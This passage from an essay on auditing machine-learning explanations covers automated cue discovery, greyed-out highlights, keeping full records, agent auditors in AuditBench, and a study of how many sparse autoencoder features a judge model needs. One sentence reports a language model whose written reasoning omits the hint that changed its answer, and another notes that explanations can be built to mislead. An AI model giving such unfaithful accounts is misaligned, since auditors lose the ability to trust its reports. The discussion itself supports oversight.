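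*UNMASK* (2026) starts from the training data. A language model reads batches of texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a small test that a computer can run on any text, so later stages can check for it the same way every time.

With either method, the auditor does not have to think of the cue. But both need a language model that can describe the cue, which may be difficult for something like a slight blur. *UNMASK* also relies on a language model to identify what is necessary for the task, so a mistake could hide a cue, as a relevance filter can. Somebody still has to decide whether a recurring reason is improper. Laughter and applause often occur together, so a classifier that uses one to detect the other might work well in a theatre and badly elsewhere.

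### Greying out and keeping the full record

Another reply is that a designer doesn't have to delete anything. Lai and colleagues' filter only greyed words out, and for debugging they suggest leaving the original explanation unchanged and adding highlights to the parts people consider relevant.

Greying out words preserves the evidence but draws the auditor's attention away from it. The ten words that the filter greyed out most often after people had critiqued the model's highlights included "this", "is", "and" and "her". The first three are probably harmless. "Her" might be harmless too, but it could also be a sign that the model treats reviews differently when they discuss a woman, and the grey makes it look the same as the other three. Greying out also doesn't reveal words that were never among the original top ten highlights.

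A more thorough solution is to keep the full explanation as well as the short one. Herman recommends building the most faithful description first and simplifying it in a separate step. For example, a program might fit a decision tree with 40 levels of questions and then cut it to 10 for the recipient. Anyone could then compare the two trees to measure what was lost. An auditor could also return to the full tree later, if an accident or complaint gave her reason to suspect the scanner.

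A full record helps only if somebody reads it and recognizes what it contains. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many people checking a web agent's work opened the full trace only if the answer already looked wrong. Automated auditors read more thoroughly, but the agent in *AuditBench* had related problems. It sometimes used a tool too little, failed to separate the evidence from the noise, or saw the evidence but didn't work out what it meant. A full record can also omit the real reason, as when a language model's written reasoning never mentions the hint that changed its answer.

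### How many features an auditor needs

When an auditor gets a shortened explanation, its length matters. Guo and colleagues studied this using their decision-theoretic measures. They trained one small language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test, they randomly picked one of the two models to continue a piece of text. The judge had to say whether it was the toxic model, based on the text, the continuation, and descriptions of the one to five most important sparse autoencoder features.

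The judge was a simulated reader, the language model Qwen3-14B, which had also written the feature descriptions.

| Features shown | Gain in the judge's accuracy over no features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

The information an ideal reasoner could get from the features rose until there were three and then levelled off, because three features alone provided nearly everything it could have learned from the case. But the judge kept improving with the fourth and fifth features, so a designer who removed them as redundant would have halved the judge's gain, from four extra correct answers in 100 to two.

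Guo and colleagues infer that the judge was not extracting all the information it had, and suggest training as a remedy. The extra features may also have helped by restating the same information, which might benefit a limited reasoner but not an ideal one. If people are like the judge in this way, they could miss the evidence in the shortest explanation that contains it.

The experiment is a limited test of this idea. It used only one model of each kind, and the judge was told to look for toxicity, so it did not have to discover an unknown fault. In the published instructions, only the version with features describes the judge as a security analyst. This difference could account for some of the gain over no features, but not for the increase between one feature and five.

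### Should machines explain more than people do?

An auditor who wants a full record wants something no human decision-maker could provide. Philosophers disagree about whether that demand is reasonable. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent people are. When a person justifies a decision, she refers to her beliefs and aims, and nobody expects her to describe the activity of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a machine's decisions should generally be of the same kind, and that rules demanding more could set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

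The case for short explanations is strongest for someone affected by a single decision. An applicant who is refused a loan can do more with "your income is too low" than with a thousand feature scores. Like a model's explanation, the reasons people give for their decisions may not reflect how they made them. If we still let a loan officer decide, it seems arbitrary to reject a more accurate program because its explanation is equally brief.

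Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms, and they apply this argument to automated transport. The evidence on selective explanations independently supports their view. People guess to fill the gaps in each other's explanations, and these guesses can be wrong when the explanation comes from a machine, as Jacovi and Goldberg's select-predict models show. Explanations can also be built to mislead, and a fault in a widely used model can affect far more people than one officer's prejudice. In one respect, a machine can meet a stricter standard more easily, because an auditor can change "Iran" to "Hawaii" and run the model again, but can't make a loan officer forget an applicant and decide again.

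The two sides disagree less once we separate the applicant from the auditor. To find out whether a loan officer discriminates, we look at her files, compare her decisions on similar applicants, and perhaps send her test applications that differ only in the name, rather than rely on her stated reasons. A short explanation may be enough for the applicant, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But even if we treat machines no more strictly than people, an auditor would still be able to see the records and run independent tests.
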